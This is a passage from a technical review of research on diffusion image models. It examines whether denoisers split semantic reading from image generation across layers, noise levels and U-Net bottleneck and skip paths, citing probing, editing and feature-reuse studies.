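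In DiT, which has no such connections, block 14 had the purest units of the five blocks Kim and colleagues tested between 6 and 22. Their classifier reached 88.6% there, the same as on the best stage of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 87.5% at block 10. The peak at block 14 agrees fairly well with Xiang and colleagues' blocks 12 and 13, but not with Yu and colleagues' layer 20. Several differences between the experiments could have moved the peak. The three used different images, Kim and colleagues' classifier has 40 million parameters, far more than a linear probe, and SiT predicts velocity where DiT predicts noise.

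### When a label or prompt supplies the semantics

Xiang and colleagues used a null label, and Kim and colleagues used an empty prompt, so that their probes could not simply recover information supplied in the label or prompt. When Kim and colleagues supplied a prompt that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had inferred from the picture, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.0% on pet breeds but stayed at about 65% on aircraft types.

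Probing with the null label doesn't undo the effect of training with labels. When Chen and colleagues trained their model without labels, probe accuracy rose from 57.5% to about 62%, even though FID worsened from 11.6 to more than 30. They hypothesise that inferring the class from the image is less useful to a network that is given the label. If so, probes of class-conditional models understate what a network can learn from denoising alone. Null-label probes also examine the network while it denoises without a label, but these models usually generate images with one, and their blocks may function differently then.

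Some of the semantic content may come from the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues started with an autoencoder trained with a perceptual loss, which penalises differences between the features that an image classifier computes for the original and reconstructed images. That classifier had been trained on ImageNet labels. When they trained the autoencoder without this loss, the denoiser's probe accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.4%, so about four points of its accuracy depended on latents shaped indirectly by those labels.

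*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) makes the most sweeping claim about conditioning. Stable Diffusion passes its prompts through CLIP's text encoder. Braunstein and colleagues gave the model one-word prompts, drawn from 1,000 nouns such as "bear", and trained linear probes to predict people's ratings of each noun on 229 questions, such as whether the thing is dangerous or lightweight. They probed the layers of the text encoder, and the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of 50 sampling steps.

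The error was lowest at the last layer of the text encoder. It was higher at the bottleneck, where it stayed nearly constant throughout sampling, and highest at the output, where it rose over the early steps before levelling off. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the semantic representation comes from CLIP and that the diffusion process acts as a "visual decoder". On this view, the text encoder serves as the reading part and the whole U-Net belongs to the generating part.

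The experiment can't support so broad a conclusion. The ratings describe the nouns used as prompts, not the generated pictures. CLIP therefore receives the word that determines the answer, while the U-Net's activations also describe details of the picture, such as a particular bear and its setting. A U-Net that recognised everything in its input could still score lower than CLIP. Braunstein and colleagues also did not probe the middle of the expanding path, where the other U-Net studies found the richest features. The U-Nets of Baranchuk and colleagues and of Xiang and colleagues received no prompts, yet their activations revealed horse parts and object classes, so denoisers can certainly learn semantic content without text. Braunstein and colleagues name unconditional models as a next step.

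Their result does support the narrower point that, in a prompted model, semantic content at the bottleneck may have come from the text through cross-attention. A probe cannot distinguish this content from what the U-Net extracted from the noisy latent. A text-to-image model may get much of the semantic information from its prompt that an unconditional model has to extract from its noisy input.

### Why accuracy falls after the peak

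In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the semantic content is still present in late layers but has become harder to decode, whereas the usual explanation is that these layers give up semantics for detail. They trained diffusion transformers under matched conditions and tested each layer on semantic correspondence. Given a point on one object, such as a cat's left ear, the task is to find the matching point on another object of the same kind. Their basic test, which needs no training, compares activations directly and chooses the most similar position.

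This score rises and falls with depth like the others. Meng and colleagues added a single trainable linear layer before the comparison. This improved scores throughout the network, but most after the peak. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that no direction dominates, also helped after the peak. They infer that the late blocks add the prediction to the residual stream, where it partly obscures the semantic signal. They allow that the signal may also become finer-grained.

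To illustrate covering with a made-up example, suppose that at the peak, two equally common classes lie at +1 and −1 along some direction in activation space, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier using that direction is right 84% of the time. Later blocks then add detail unrelated to the class, with a standard deviation of 2 along the same direction. The total standard deviation rises to √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 and accuracy drops to 67%, although no block has removed any class information. If the same detail also appears by itself along another direction, a trained linear probe can subtract it and return to 84%. A direct comparison of activations can't do this because it has no weights.

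This can't be the full explanation for SiT, because Yu and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and accuracy still fell. But they averaged over all 256 tokens before probing. If a feature marks the object in only 20 tokens, averaging reduces it to about 8% of its original strength, while a probe applied to each token separately receives it at full strength. Averaging may lower accuracy more in late layers than in middle ones, because late layers are preparing a separate prediction for each patch.

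The choice of activations within a block also affects probe results. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared probes on different modules in image-recognition and language transformers. Choosing the best module and layer together gave substantially larger gains than choosing only the best layer of the residual stream. Denoisers may behave differently, but the residual-stream curve is only one of several possible curves for the same network.

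The shape of the curve also depends on what the network predicts. Meng and colleagues found that the rise starts later in models that predict a mixture of image and noise, such as velocity, than in models whose target is closer to pure image or pure noise. A noise-predicting model trained with extra weight on very noisy inputs had a much lower peak. They attribute this to the task being trivial when the input is almost all noise, because the network can nearly copy the input to the output without recognising anything.

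Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, offer a related account for transformers that work on pixels in large patches. A network that outputs the velocity, (z_t − z)/t, has to carry the details of z_t through to its last layer, but one that outputs the clean image doesn't, because the sampler can add z_t back using the formula. For patches of 16 × 16 pixels, eight of 768 directions account for 90% of the variation in clean patches, compared with 668 for the velocity. Linear probes found much stronger class features in the network that predicted clean images.

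The velocity model in this comparison barely worked, with an FID of 139.83 against 10.19, so its weak semantics may have been part of a general failure. Chen and colleagues' results are partly consistent with Liang and colleagues' account. A noise-predicting model on full-size pixel patches reached only 23.6% accuracy on ImageNet, far below the same design on compressed latents. On those latents, however, switching the prediction target from noise to clean images lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 62.4%. Having to carry noise probably matters most when each patch contains a lot of it.

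### A gradient of content, without a boundary

The rise and fall in probe accuracy across layers is good evidence that the kind of content easily read from the residual stream changes with depth. The pattern appears in both U-Nets and transformers, and with an untrained probe, a linear probe and a convolutional probe. This loosely passes the location test, since object classes are easier to read at some depths than at others.

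The peak does not mark the end of one circuit and the start of another. Suppose class features build up steadily through the last block, while information needed for the output builds up slowly at first and then faster. Probe accuracy would peak where the added output information began to interfere more than the added class features helped, even if no block changed function. Meng and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern when they used linear regression to predict the clean latent and DINOv2's features for the same image from each block. The DINOv2 features were most predictable near the peak, but the clean latent became steadily more predictable throughout the network, so output information was already accumulating while the semantic features were still improving.

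The curves also don't show which blocks the final prediction depends on. Meng and colleagues tested this by setting the MLP outputs to zero in the first group of blocks, before the semantic score starts to rise. The correspondence score improved, but the prediction error rose from 0.385 to 0.418. Doing the same to an equal number of blocks during the rise lowered the correspondence score and increased the error to 0.426. The first group's MLP outputs therefore matter almost as much to the prediction as those of the blocks where the semantics form, even though removing them improves the correspondence score.

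## Division of labour between noise levels

The work could also be divided by noise level rather than by depth. A sampler runs the same denoiser at every noise level t, so the network could determine the content of the picture when t is high and add detail when t is low, using all of its layers for both. No group of blocks would then be dedicated to semantic representation.

Each sampling step passes the next one only a latent, with no internal activations. Two good denoisers trained on the same latents could therefore split the sampling without further training, with one running the steps above t = 0.5 and the other the steps below it. This means a division between noise levels would pass the replacement test almost automatically. Evidence is still needed on whether the denoiser does different work at different noise levels.

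### Probe accuracy at different noise levels

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, studied how the quality of a denoiser's features varies with noise. They write the noisy input as x = z + σε. Dividing the straight-line formula by 1 − t gives the same expression with σ = t/(1 − t), so their σ of 0.14 corresponds to t ≈ 0.12. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for two pretrained U-Nets that denoise pixels.

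| Noise level t | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.7% | 32.2% |
| 0.06 | 95.2% | 43.1% |
| 0.12 | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| 0.23 | 91.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.37 | 85.3% | 42.1% |
| 0.66 | 56.2% | 15.1% |

Accuracy falls at high noise because the input no longer shows the object clearly. The initial rise in accuracy as noise increases from near zero is more surprising, since an almost clean image holds more information about its class than a noisier one. The size of this rise varies a lot. It is small for DiT-XL, for which Li and colleagues measured 73.5% at t ≈ 0.01 and a maximum of 76.1% at t ≈ 0.17.

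### Why there is a peak

To explain the peak, Li and colleagues use artificial data called a mixture of low-rank Gaussians. Each of K classes has its own small set of d directions in the space of images, at right angles to those of every other class. A clean example from class k is

z = U_k a + δ Ũ_k e,

where the columns of U_k are the directions for class k, the columns of Ũ_k are the directions for all the other classes, and a and e are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The number δ is small. The first term identifies the class, and the second stands for detail that is irrelevant to the class, such as the background of a photograph.

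The ideal denoiser for these data is

ẑ = Σ_l w_l (ζ U_l U_lᵀ + ξ Ũ_l Ũ_lᵀ) x, with ζ = 1/(1 + σ²) and ξ = δ²/(δ² + σ²).

Here w_l is the probability that x came from class l. For each class, the denoiser multiplies the input by ζ along that class's directions and by ξ along the rest. With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.6, it keeps 74% of the input along the class directions and 10% along the others, so noise makes it discard irrelevant detail first.

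Li and colleagues measure the quality of the representation with a signal-to-noise ratio, which an earlier version of the paper calls the class-specific signal-to-noise ratio. It is the average squared length of the part of ẑ that lies along the true class's directions, divided by that of everything else in ẑ. For the ideal denoiser, they derive the approximation

SNR ≈ C_t/(K − 1) · [(1 + (σ²/δ²) h(w⁺)) / (1 + (σ²/δ²) h(w⁻))]², with h(w) = (1 − δ²)w + δ².

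The average probability assigned to the correct class is w⁺, and the average assigned to each wrong class is w⁻. C_t falls as noise rises, but Li and colleagues find that it has little effect on the shape of the curve. More noise increases σ²/δ², which raises the ratio as long as w⁺ is well above w⁻. More noise also makes the class harder to infer, so w⁺ and w⁻ get closer to each other and the fraction in brackets approaches one.

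We can separate these effects by assuming that the denoiser always knows the class. From the formula for ẑ, the ratio is then (δ² + σ²) / ((K − 1) δ⁴ (1 + σ²)), which keeps rising with noise. The table compares this ratio with the one Li and colleagues measured in a small trained denoiser, for two classes and δ = 0.2.

| Noise level t | Class always known | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
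| 0.06 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| 0.12 | 36.5 | 35.8 |
| 0.23 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| 0.37 | 178 | 20.8 |
| 0.52 | 350 | 4.1 |

The columns nearly agree up to t = 0.12 because the class is still obvious. By t = 0.37, uncertainty about the class outweighs the benefit of discarding detail.

The peak depends on the data. In this model, every class is centred on the same point, and the classes differ only in the directions in which they vary. When Li and colleagues used well-separated clusters, accuracy started at 100% and only fell as noise rose. Photographs presumably lie between these two cases, which may be why the peak is pronounced for some models and datasets and slight for others.

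The denoiser in this theory has almost no depth. It projects the input onto the class directions, weights the results, and maps them directly back to an image. The peak over noise levels still appears, even though the denoiser's features and output hold the same information, so such a peak is not evidence that early layers encode the input and late layers generate the image.

### Changing only the noise-level setting

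The network receives the noise level t as a separate input, so an experimenter can change it without changing the image. Li and colleagues fed clean images to U-Nets trained on small photographs and varied only t. Probe accuracy still peaked at an intermediate value, so the network must compute different features when t changes. This is the most direct evidence for the noise-level account, although the network is never trained on clean images labelled as very noisy.

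Training at one noise level also affects the features a model learns for others. Li and colleagues trained ten denoisers, each for a single noise level, and compared them with one diffusion model trained on all levels. The shared model had better features, especially at low noise, where the specialists mostly learned to copy their input. A specialist for almost clean CIFAR-10 images reached 32.3% probe accuracy, and training the same network on three noise levels raised this to 58.6%. So some of the semantic content at low noise exists because the same weights must also work at higher noise. These experiments compared features rather than generated pictures, and a specialist with poor features might still remove a little noise well.

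### The trade-off with generation, and memorisation

In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between representation and generation. They scored the denoiser's one-step estimates of the clean image at each noise level. FID was best at the lowest noise and worsened steadily as noise increased, while the accuracy of classifying these estimates peaked at intermediate noise. They attribute the difference to class-irrelevant detail, which a faithful image needs but a classifier does better without.

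This trade-off is between noise levels, and a diffusion model passes through all of them when it generates an image. It can therefore use semantic features at intermediate noise and preserve detail near the end of sampling. The result is not evidence that a network with better features must generate worse images.

The peak can also disappear when a network memorises its training data. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 images from CIFAR-10. With enough images, the networks produced new pictures and showed the peak. With few images, they reproduced their training data, and accuracy only fell as noise rose. In a single training run on 4,096 images, the peak appeared early and faded as the network began to memorise. A plausible reason is that a network that only has to recognise individual training images can use a patch of background as easily as the shape of a dog,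 so it gains nothing by discarding the background. The peak seems to depend on the network having learned structure that many images share.

### How much information goes to fine detail

Premkumar (2026), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, measures what the network contributes at each noise level without looking at its features. Noising destroys information, and the network has to put it back during generation. Premkumar writes the network's output as a correction e to a process that would otherwise leave pure noise as pure noise, and defines the "neural entropy" as

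S = ∫ ½ g(t)² E‖e(z_t, t)‖² dt,

where g(t) sets how fast the noising process adds noise. For a perfectly trained network, S is the amount of information needed to turn the distribution of noise into the distribution of images. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A similar integral gives the mutual information between an image and its label y, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

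I = ∫ ½ g(t)² E‖e(z_t, t, y) − e(z_t, t)‖² dt.

Premkumar estimated both for U-Nets that denoise pixels. The last column gives the most information a label could carry, which is the natural logarithm of the number of classes.

| Dataset | Neural entropy (nats) | Label information (nats) | Upper limit for a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,018 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,776 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
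| Tiny ImageNet | 29,586 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

All three label estimates are impossibly high, which Premkumar attributes to imperfect training. The conclusion still holds, because the true share must be even smaller than the estimated 0.03% to 0.2%.

The network supplies much of the total information close to t = 0, where it restores fine texture. Texture accounts for so much information because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Suppose one pixel equals its neighbour plus a random difference a tenth as large as the pixel's usual variation. Under a Gaussian model, their mutual information is ½ ln(1 + 10²) ≈ 2.3 nats. If the difference shrinks to a hundredth, the mutual information doubles to 4.6 nats. A single pair of pixels can therefore account for as much information as a choice between ten classes, and an image contains thousands of pairs.

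The labels' tiny share of the total is less informative than it looks. A ten-way label can hold at most 2.3 nats, regardless of how the network works, and it omits other semantic information, such as a dog's pose or a room's layout. The total is also somewhat arbitrary because it grows without limit as pixels approach perfect correlation. The result about where the label matters along the noising process is more useful.

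Near t = 0, the corrections with and without the label both become very large because they must push the latent onto the thin set of realistic images. They push in almost the same way, so the difference between them stays small. Premkumar checked this with Gaussian data, varying how flat the data were in some directions. As the data became flatter, the neural entropy grew rapidly while the mutual information stayed finite. The trained models still estimated the mutual information correctly until the flattening became extreme.

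For images, Premkumar trained an encoder alongside the denoiser to give it a compressed code for each picture. The denoiser used one code below a chosen noise level and another above it, and neither network saw any labels. With the boundary a tenth of the way through the noising process, the low-noise code for MNIST showed no grouping by digit, while the high-noise code formed clear clusters. Raising the boundary shifted class information into the low-noise code.

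Premkumar concludes that the low-noise steps contain little class information. The experiment shows that these steps don't need a code specifying the class, but this could be because the class is already visible in their input, as a lightly noised "7" still looks like a 7. The experiment leaves open whether the steps use that information. Li and colleagues' probes recovered the class with 93.7% accuracy at t ≈ 0.01, so the information is available at that noise level.

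### What this means for classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance replaces the usual correction with

e(z_t, t, y) + w [e(z_t, t, y) − e(z_t, t)],

where w is the guidance strength. The bracket is the same difference that appears in the integral for mutual information. It is largest before the final steps and fades as they fill in texture, so guidance mostly changes what the picture shows. Premkumar offers this as the reason guidance works even though labels carry so little of the total information. Guidance also distorts the distribution of images, and in Gaussian experiments its effect levelled off as w increased.

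The one-number denoiser with classes centred on +2 and −2 behaves similarly. For an input of 0.3, revealing that the class is positive changes the estimate of the clean value by 1.85 at t = 0.9, by 0.41 at t = 0.5 and by 0.001 at t = 0.1, when the class can already be inferred from the input.

### Separable information and separable parts

Premkumar's title refers to separable information, not separable circuits. Neural entropy and mutual information, like the denoising loss, depend only on the network's outputs and not on how its blocks produce them. Premkumar makes no claim about the denoiser's layers.

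Separable information in the data and separate circuits in the network could easily occur without each other. Class and texture could be nearly independent in the data while every block handles both. A network could also use separate blocks for two features that are strongly correlated in photographs. Separate circuits are easier to imagine when the information is separable, because they would have little to communicate, but finding them requires an experiment on the network.

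### Denoising semantics ahead of texture

If semantics come first in ordinary generation, making that order explicit might improve a model. *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving the denoiser two latents for each image. The 32-channel texture latent comes from an ordinary autoencoder, and the 16-channel semantic latent comes from compressing DINOv2's features. One diffusion transformer receives both latents, each at its own noise level, and predicts a velocity for each.

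The sampler denoises the semantic latent ahead of the texture latent, with an offset of 0.3. It first denoises only the semantic latent, from t = 1 to t = 0.7, while the texture latent remains pure noise. It then denoises both together, so when the texture latent is at t = 0.8, the semantic latent is at t = 0.5. Once the semantic latent is clean, the sampler finishes denoising the texture latent, from t = 0.3 to t = 0. The autoencoder turns only the texture latent into pixels, and the semantic latent is discarded.

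Pan and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time to LightningDiT-XL, a later diffusion transformer, training each version for 400,000 steps on ImageNet.

| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| LightningDiT-XL | 8.17 |
| With representation alignment | 7.08 |
| With alignment and semantic latents, no offset | 5.24 |
| With alignment, semantic latents and an offset of 0.3 | 3.03 |

The third row is the important control because it has the same two latents as the final model but denoises them in step. The drop in FID from 5.24 to 3.03 therefore comes from the order alone. An offset between the latents also helped ReDi, an existing method that normally denoises them together, lowering its FID from 5.33 to 4.41. With much longer training and guidance, the final model reached an FID of 1.06, and a larger version reached 1.04.

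The other control is an offset of 1, which finishes the semantics before starting on the texture. This was worse than an offset of 0.3, and FID rose as the offset increased beyond 0.3. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, since the model learns to generate texture from correct semantic latents but must later rely on its own imperfect ones. Wang and colleagues' decomposition over denoising steps implies that every order is exact in principle, so the best offset depends as much on the errors of trained networks as on images.

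The method helped less with VA-VAE, an autoencoder whose latents already mix semantics with texture, lowering FID only from 4.52 to 4.14. Pan and colleagues suggest that entangled latents leave less room to denoise one kind of content ahead of the other. The choice of semantic features also mattered, since replacing DINOv2 with MAE gave an FID of 6.29, worse than DINOv2 with no offset.

These results show that a semantic description is more useful to a denoiser when it is less noisy than the texture. They don't show what an ordinary denoiser does, because a pretrained encoder supplied the semantics as a separate input. They also don't show that the network has two separate parts, since the same blocks process both latents at every step.

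One result does connect noise levels with depth. Representation alignment worked best at block 2 in this model, whereas Yu and colleagues had found block 8 best in an ordinary model. Pan and colleagues explain that the network now only has to decode semantics from a latent that already contains them, which takes fewer blocks than extracting them from scratch. The difference is slight, with an FID of 3.03 for block 2 and 3.16 for block 8, but we would expect it if the reading part took up more blocks when the semantics were harder to read.

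### Telling the two divisions apart

A diffusion model can divide labour across both noise levels and layers. At every step, early blocks might build a semantic representation and late blocks generate the output, with most of the uncertainty about content resolved at high noise and most of the texture added at low noise. The boundary between these blocks could also shift with the noise level, so that building the representation takes 20 blocks when the input is very noisy and five when it is nearly clean. Or there might be no stable boundary, with each block's function changing as t falls.

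Probing every block at every noise level would help distinguish these possibilities, which varying only the layer or only the noise level can't do. If the peak stayed at the same block throughout, the layers would seem to have fixed roles, but if it moved, the division of labour between layers would depend on t. In Baranchuk and colleagues' U-Nets, blocks in the middle of the decoder scored highest at every noise level they tried, which offers some support for fixed roles. Li and colleagues chose the best layer separately at each noise level for the U-Net results above, so those results can't be used to tell whether the peak moved. The earlier version of their paper leaves the analysis of layers to future work.

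Raw accuracy would be a poor measure for such a grid because all blocks do badly when the input is almost all noise. Dividing it by the accuracy of a good classifier trained on equally noisy images would show how much of the available information each block had made easy to read.

A second grid could measure what each block contributes at different noise levels. An experimenter would disable one block over one narrow range of noise levels and measure how much the prediction worsens, scoring coarse content and fine detail separately. Scoring the single denoising step would be better than scoring the finished picture, because at t = 0.1 the latent already fixes the object. Disabling a reading block there might leave the object unchanged even if the block was still reading it.

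Diffusion transformers also allow a more direct test, since every block receives the noise level separately. Li and colleagues changed the noise level given to the whole network. Changing it for a few blocks at a time, while holding the input constant, would identify the blocks whose computation depends on it. If only changes to the late blocks had an effect, the early blocks would be performing the same computation at every noise level.

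## U-Nets: the bottleneck, the skip connections and reusable encoder features

In a U-Net, the contracting path (usually called the encoder) could compute a semantic representation and pass it through the bottleneck to the expanding path (the decoder), which could generate from it. The network's shape alone doesn't show that the paths have these separate functions. As Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) point out in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, only the architecture distinguishes these components, and training optimises the whole network for a single denoising loss.

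### Editing a picture at the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, made faces smile by adding a vector Δh to the bottleneck activations of a frozen U-Net. To find Δh, they compared the denoiser's estimates of the clean image with and without it. They adjusted Δh until adding it changed the image's CLIP features in the same direction as changing the phrase "face" to "smiling face". A penalty discouraged other changes to the image.

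The shift enters the sampling formula in an unusual way. On the straight-line schedule, we can write a sampling step as a new mixture of the estimated clean image ẑ and the estimated noise ε̂:

z_{t−Δ} = (1 − t + Δ) ẑ + (t − Δ) ε̂.

The network predicts the noise ε̂, which gives the clean-image estimate ẑ = (z_t − t ε̂)/(1 − t). If an edit changes ε̂ by δ, the noise term in the sampling step changes by (t − Δ)δ and the clean-image term by −(1 − t + Δ)·t/(1 − t)·δ. These changes nearly cancel, leaving −Δ/(1 − t)·δ, which is −0.04δ at t = 0.5 with a step of Δ = 0.02. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the shifted bottleneck only for the clean-image term and keep the original ε̂ in the noise term. The change is then −0.52δ, 13 times as large.

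Kwon and colleagues prove the cancellation for a different noise schedule and conclude that a symmetric shift has a negligible effect. This is true of a single step, but the effects can add up over the many small steps a sampler takes. Classifier-free guidance, for example, shifts both terms and clearly changes the image. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) treats the asymmetry as a way to amplify edits, and gets very similar edits without it by using a larger shift.

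A Δh that makes one face smile also makes other faces smile. Scaling it changes the strength of the smile, and adding the vectors for two attributes produces both. Nearly the same Δh works at every edited step. Random shifts of the same size at the bottleneck leave the image realistic, whereas random shifts of ε̂ badly distort it. Kwon and colleagues edit only the noisier steps, then sample normally, then add some fresh noise near the end to improve quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still describes bottleneck editing with this three-stage procedure.

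Unlike a probe, these edits show that the bottleneck affects what the picture contains, but not that it holds everything the expanding path needs. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method seldom changes the overall style or peripheral objects. A small shift also leaves most of the original bottleneck activations in place, along with all the features in the skip connections.

### Replacing the bottleneck

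Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the bottleneck alone determines the picture. They converted two photographs into the starting noise that would reproduce them. They then regenerated the first photograph while replacing its bottleneck activations with those from the second. The resulting image showed the person from the second photograph with the colours and background of the first, but was badly distorted.

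Jeong and colleagues attribute the distortion to a mismatch between the bottleneck and the skip connections. The overall size of the bottleneck activations correlates with that of the matching skip features at roughly 0.3 or more within a single run, but at about zero between different images. Adding the two sets of bottleneck activations gave an FID of 49.94. Rescaling the inserted activations to the original size and blending the two sets lowered it to 32.09.

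Fifty people then judged which source photograph each feature of the blended faces came from. They chose the inserted face 94% of the time for glasses and 75% for the jaw line, but only 4% for hair colour and 6% for skin colour. These figures probably exaggerate the division, because the full method includes a correction that restores elements of the original image, but the simple replacement showed the same tendency. The division isn't quite between semantics and detail, because a background is also part of what a picture shows.

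The effect is less clear in Stable Diffusion. Jeong and colleagues saw somewhat similar behaviour there, but *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) found that swapping the bottleneck made an almost imperceptible difference and that certain skip connections carried the spatial content.

The sizes of these features make that result less surprising. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bottleneck has 1,280 channels at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 81,920 numbers, five times as many as the 64 × 64 × 4 latent. The bottleneck therefore reduces spatial resolution without having to summarise the input. The skip connections carry about 6.6 million numbers, 81 times as many as the bottleneck.

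### Scaling the backbone and the skip connections

At each stage of the expanding path, the network joins the features from the previous block, called the backbone features, to the features from a skip connection. *FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the backbone features by a factor b and the skip features by a factor s just before joining them. Raising b clearly improved Stable Diffusion's images and reduced their high-frequency content, which includes noise as well as edges and texture. Changing s had little visible effect. The skip features contained a lot of high-frequency information.

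Si and colleagues conclude that the backbone does most of the denoising and that the skip connections mainly supply high-frequency features. Their method amplifies half of the backbone channels, most strongly where the average activation is high. Because this amplification can make textures too smooth, the method also weakens the low frequencies in the skip features. In a study with 35 participants, the modified model received about 85% of the votes for both image quality and agreement with the prompt.

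The experiment doesn't isolate the bottleneck, because after the first stage of the expanding path the backbone features already include information from earlier skip connections. The small effect of s shows only that the network tolerates some rescaling of the skip features, but it could still depend heavily on them. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) found that amplifying the skip features adds detail while preserving the content.

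Some of FreeU's improvement may come from its effect on the sampler. *F-scheduler* (2025) found that FreeU makes the sampler move further at the beginning, much as a different choice of time steps would. This effect matters most when sampling uses few steps. Better images are therefore not direct evidence that the network had been underusing the semantics in its backbone.

### Reusing features from the contracting path

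If the contracting path reads the image, its output might remain useful for several denoising steps. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Diffusion*, tested this in Stable Diffusion. They first measured how much each block's activations change between adjacent steps, using the mean squared difference

D = ‖a_t − a_{t−Δ}‖² / n,

where n is the number of activations. The maximum was below 0.4 in the contracting path and about 5 in the expanding path.

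D isn't adjusted for the size of the activations, so this comparison exaggerates the contrast if the expanding path has larger ones. Activations 3.5 times as large would give a D about 12 times as large for the same proportional change, which would account for nearly all of the difference.

The reuse experiment is more informative. Li, Hu and colleagues ran the contracting path at only nine of 50 steps, mostly near the start, where its features change fastest. At the other steps, the expanding path received the stored features, the current noise level and the prompt. The final 15 steps all used the last stored set. Because the expanding path did not need a new latent at each of these steps, it could process several steps in parallel. Sampling time fell 41%, from 2.42 to 1.42 seconds per image, compared with 24% without parallel processing.

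The table gives results for 10,000 prompts. The CLIP score measures how well the image matches the prompt, and higher is better.

| Sampling method | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, 50 steps | 21.75 | 0.773 |
| Contracting path reused | 21.71 | 0.779 |
| Contracting path reused, with some initial noise added back | 21.08 | 0.783 |
| Expanding path reused | 22.97 | 0.758 |
| Both paths reused | 23.69 | 0.742 |
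| Full network, 25 steps | 22.16 | 0.761 |
| Full network, nine steps | 27.58 | 0.735 |

Reusing the contracting path barely changed the FID. The improvement to 21.08 came from adding back a little of the starting noise in later steps, which restored texture that the reuse had smoothed away.

These results support a limited form of independence. The contracting path passes part of the replacement test, because the expanding path can use features computed at one noise level to make useful predictions at several. Rerunning the expanding path also seems worthwhile, since the full network did much worse with only nine steps than with nine contracting passes and 50 expanding ones. This comparison is inexact, because the nine steps need not fall at the same noise levels as the nine contracting passes.

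A simpler explanation for why reuse works is that adjacent steps have similar inputs, so many of the network's features change slowly, whatever they represent, and can be stored for a while. DeepCache, an earlier method that Li, Hu and colleagues compare with theirs, reuses features from the expanding path, and it achieved an FID of 21.53 while cutting sampling time by 56%. If features from either path can be reused, then successful reuse doesn't identify the reading part. The stored features also have to be fairly recent when they are changing quickly. With the same amount of computation but a different choice of steps for the contracting path, FID rose as high as 35.25.

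Li, Hu and colleagues infer that the semantics are mainly in the expanding path rather than the contracting path, because the model often left out objects named in the prompt, such as a man's glasses, when they reused the expanding path instead. This agrees with the probes of Baranchuk and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, which found rich semantic features partway through the expanding path. But objects could also be missing because the prompt had fewer chances to influence the picture through cross-attention, so this experiment doesn't show where the semantics are either.

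The same method speeds up DiT by about 30%. Li, Hu and colleagues treat its first 18 blocks as the encoder and the remaining ten as the decoder, because features in the first 18 change more slowly between steps. Xiang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found DiT's most semantic features before this boundary, at blocks 12 to 14, so a block's features can evidently change slowly without being the most semantic.

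*Clockwork Diffusion* (2024) instead divides a U-Net by resolution. Low-resolution features affect the layout more than they affect fine detail, and they tolerate perturbations better than high-resolution features do. Low-resolution blocks lie on both sides of the bottleneck, so this division groups the end of the contracting path with the beginning of the expanding path.

### A sparse code in the middle block

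Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for a representation in a small convolutional U-Net trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs. The network had no attention layers and received no labels, prompts or noise level, so any semantic content had to come from the noisy image. They averaged each channel's activations over all positions, which gives a measure of how strongly a feature is present but mostly omits where it is.

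They then measured how many channels were active at the input and output of each block, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ a_i)² / (d Σ a_i²),

where a_i is the average for channel i and d is the number of channels. If 128 of 512 channels are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is 128/512 = 0.25. A lower ratio means a sparser code. The ratio rises within the contracting blocks and falls sharply within the middle block, at the bottleneck, and within the expanding blocks.

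Older denoising algorithms apply a transform that concentrates the picture in a few coefficients and spreads the noise over many, then suppress the coefficients that mostly carry noise. By analogy, Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that the contracting path extracts features in preparation for denoising, and that noise removal begins in the middle block. This fits the two-part proposal fairly well, although a change in sparsity doesn't by itself show what a block contributes to the output.

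The representation, φ, comes from the output of the middle block. It consists of the 512 channel averages, averaged again over many random draws of noise added to the same photograph, and has 1/24 as many numbers as the image. Its direction changes less with noise than that of the corresponding vectors in other blocks, while its length generally grows as noise increases. Some channels respond to most photographs, and others only to particular patterns, such as dog faces or a bird on a branch.

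To find out what φ specifies, Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated new images with the same code as a target photograph. The sampler starts with noise and repeats two operations:

1. It adds the current amount of noise to the target and computes φ for both the noisy target and the current sample. It then adjusts the sample's pixels by gradient descent until the squared distance ‖φ_sample − φ_target‖² is small.
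2. It runs the whole denoiser on the adjusted sample and removes a little noise.

The samples keep the target's large-scale layout and the kinds of detail it contains, but the fine details appear in different places. The layout survives averaging over positions because the convolutions treat the area beyond the image's edge as zeros, so deep features can depend on their distance from the border. This affects large patterns most, because the features that detect them cover much of the image.

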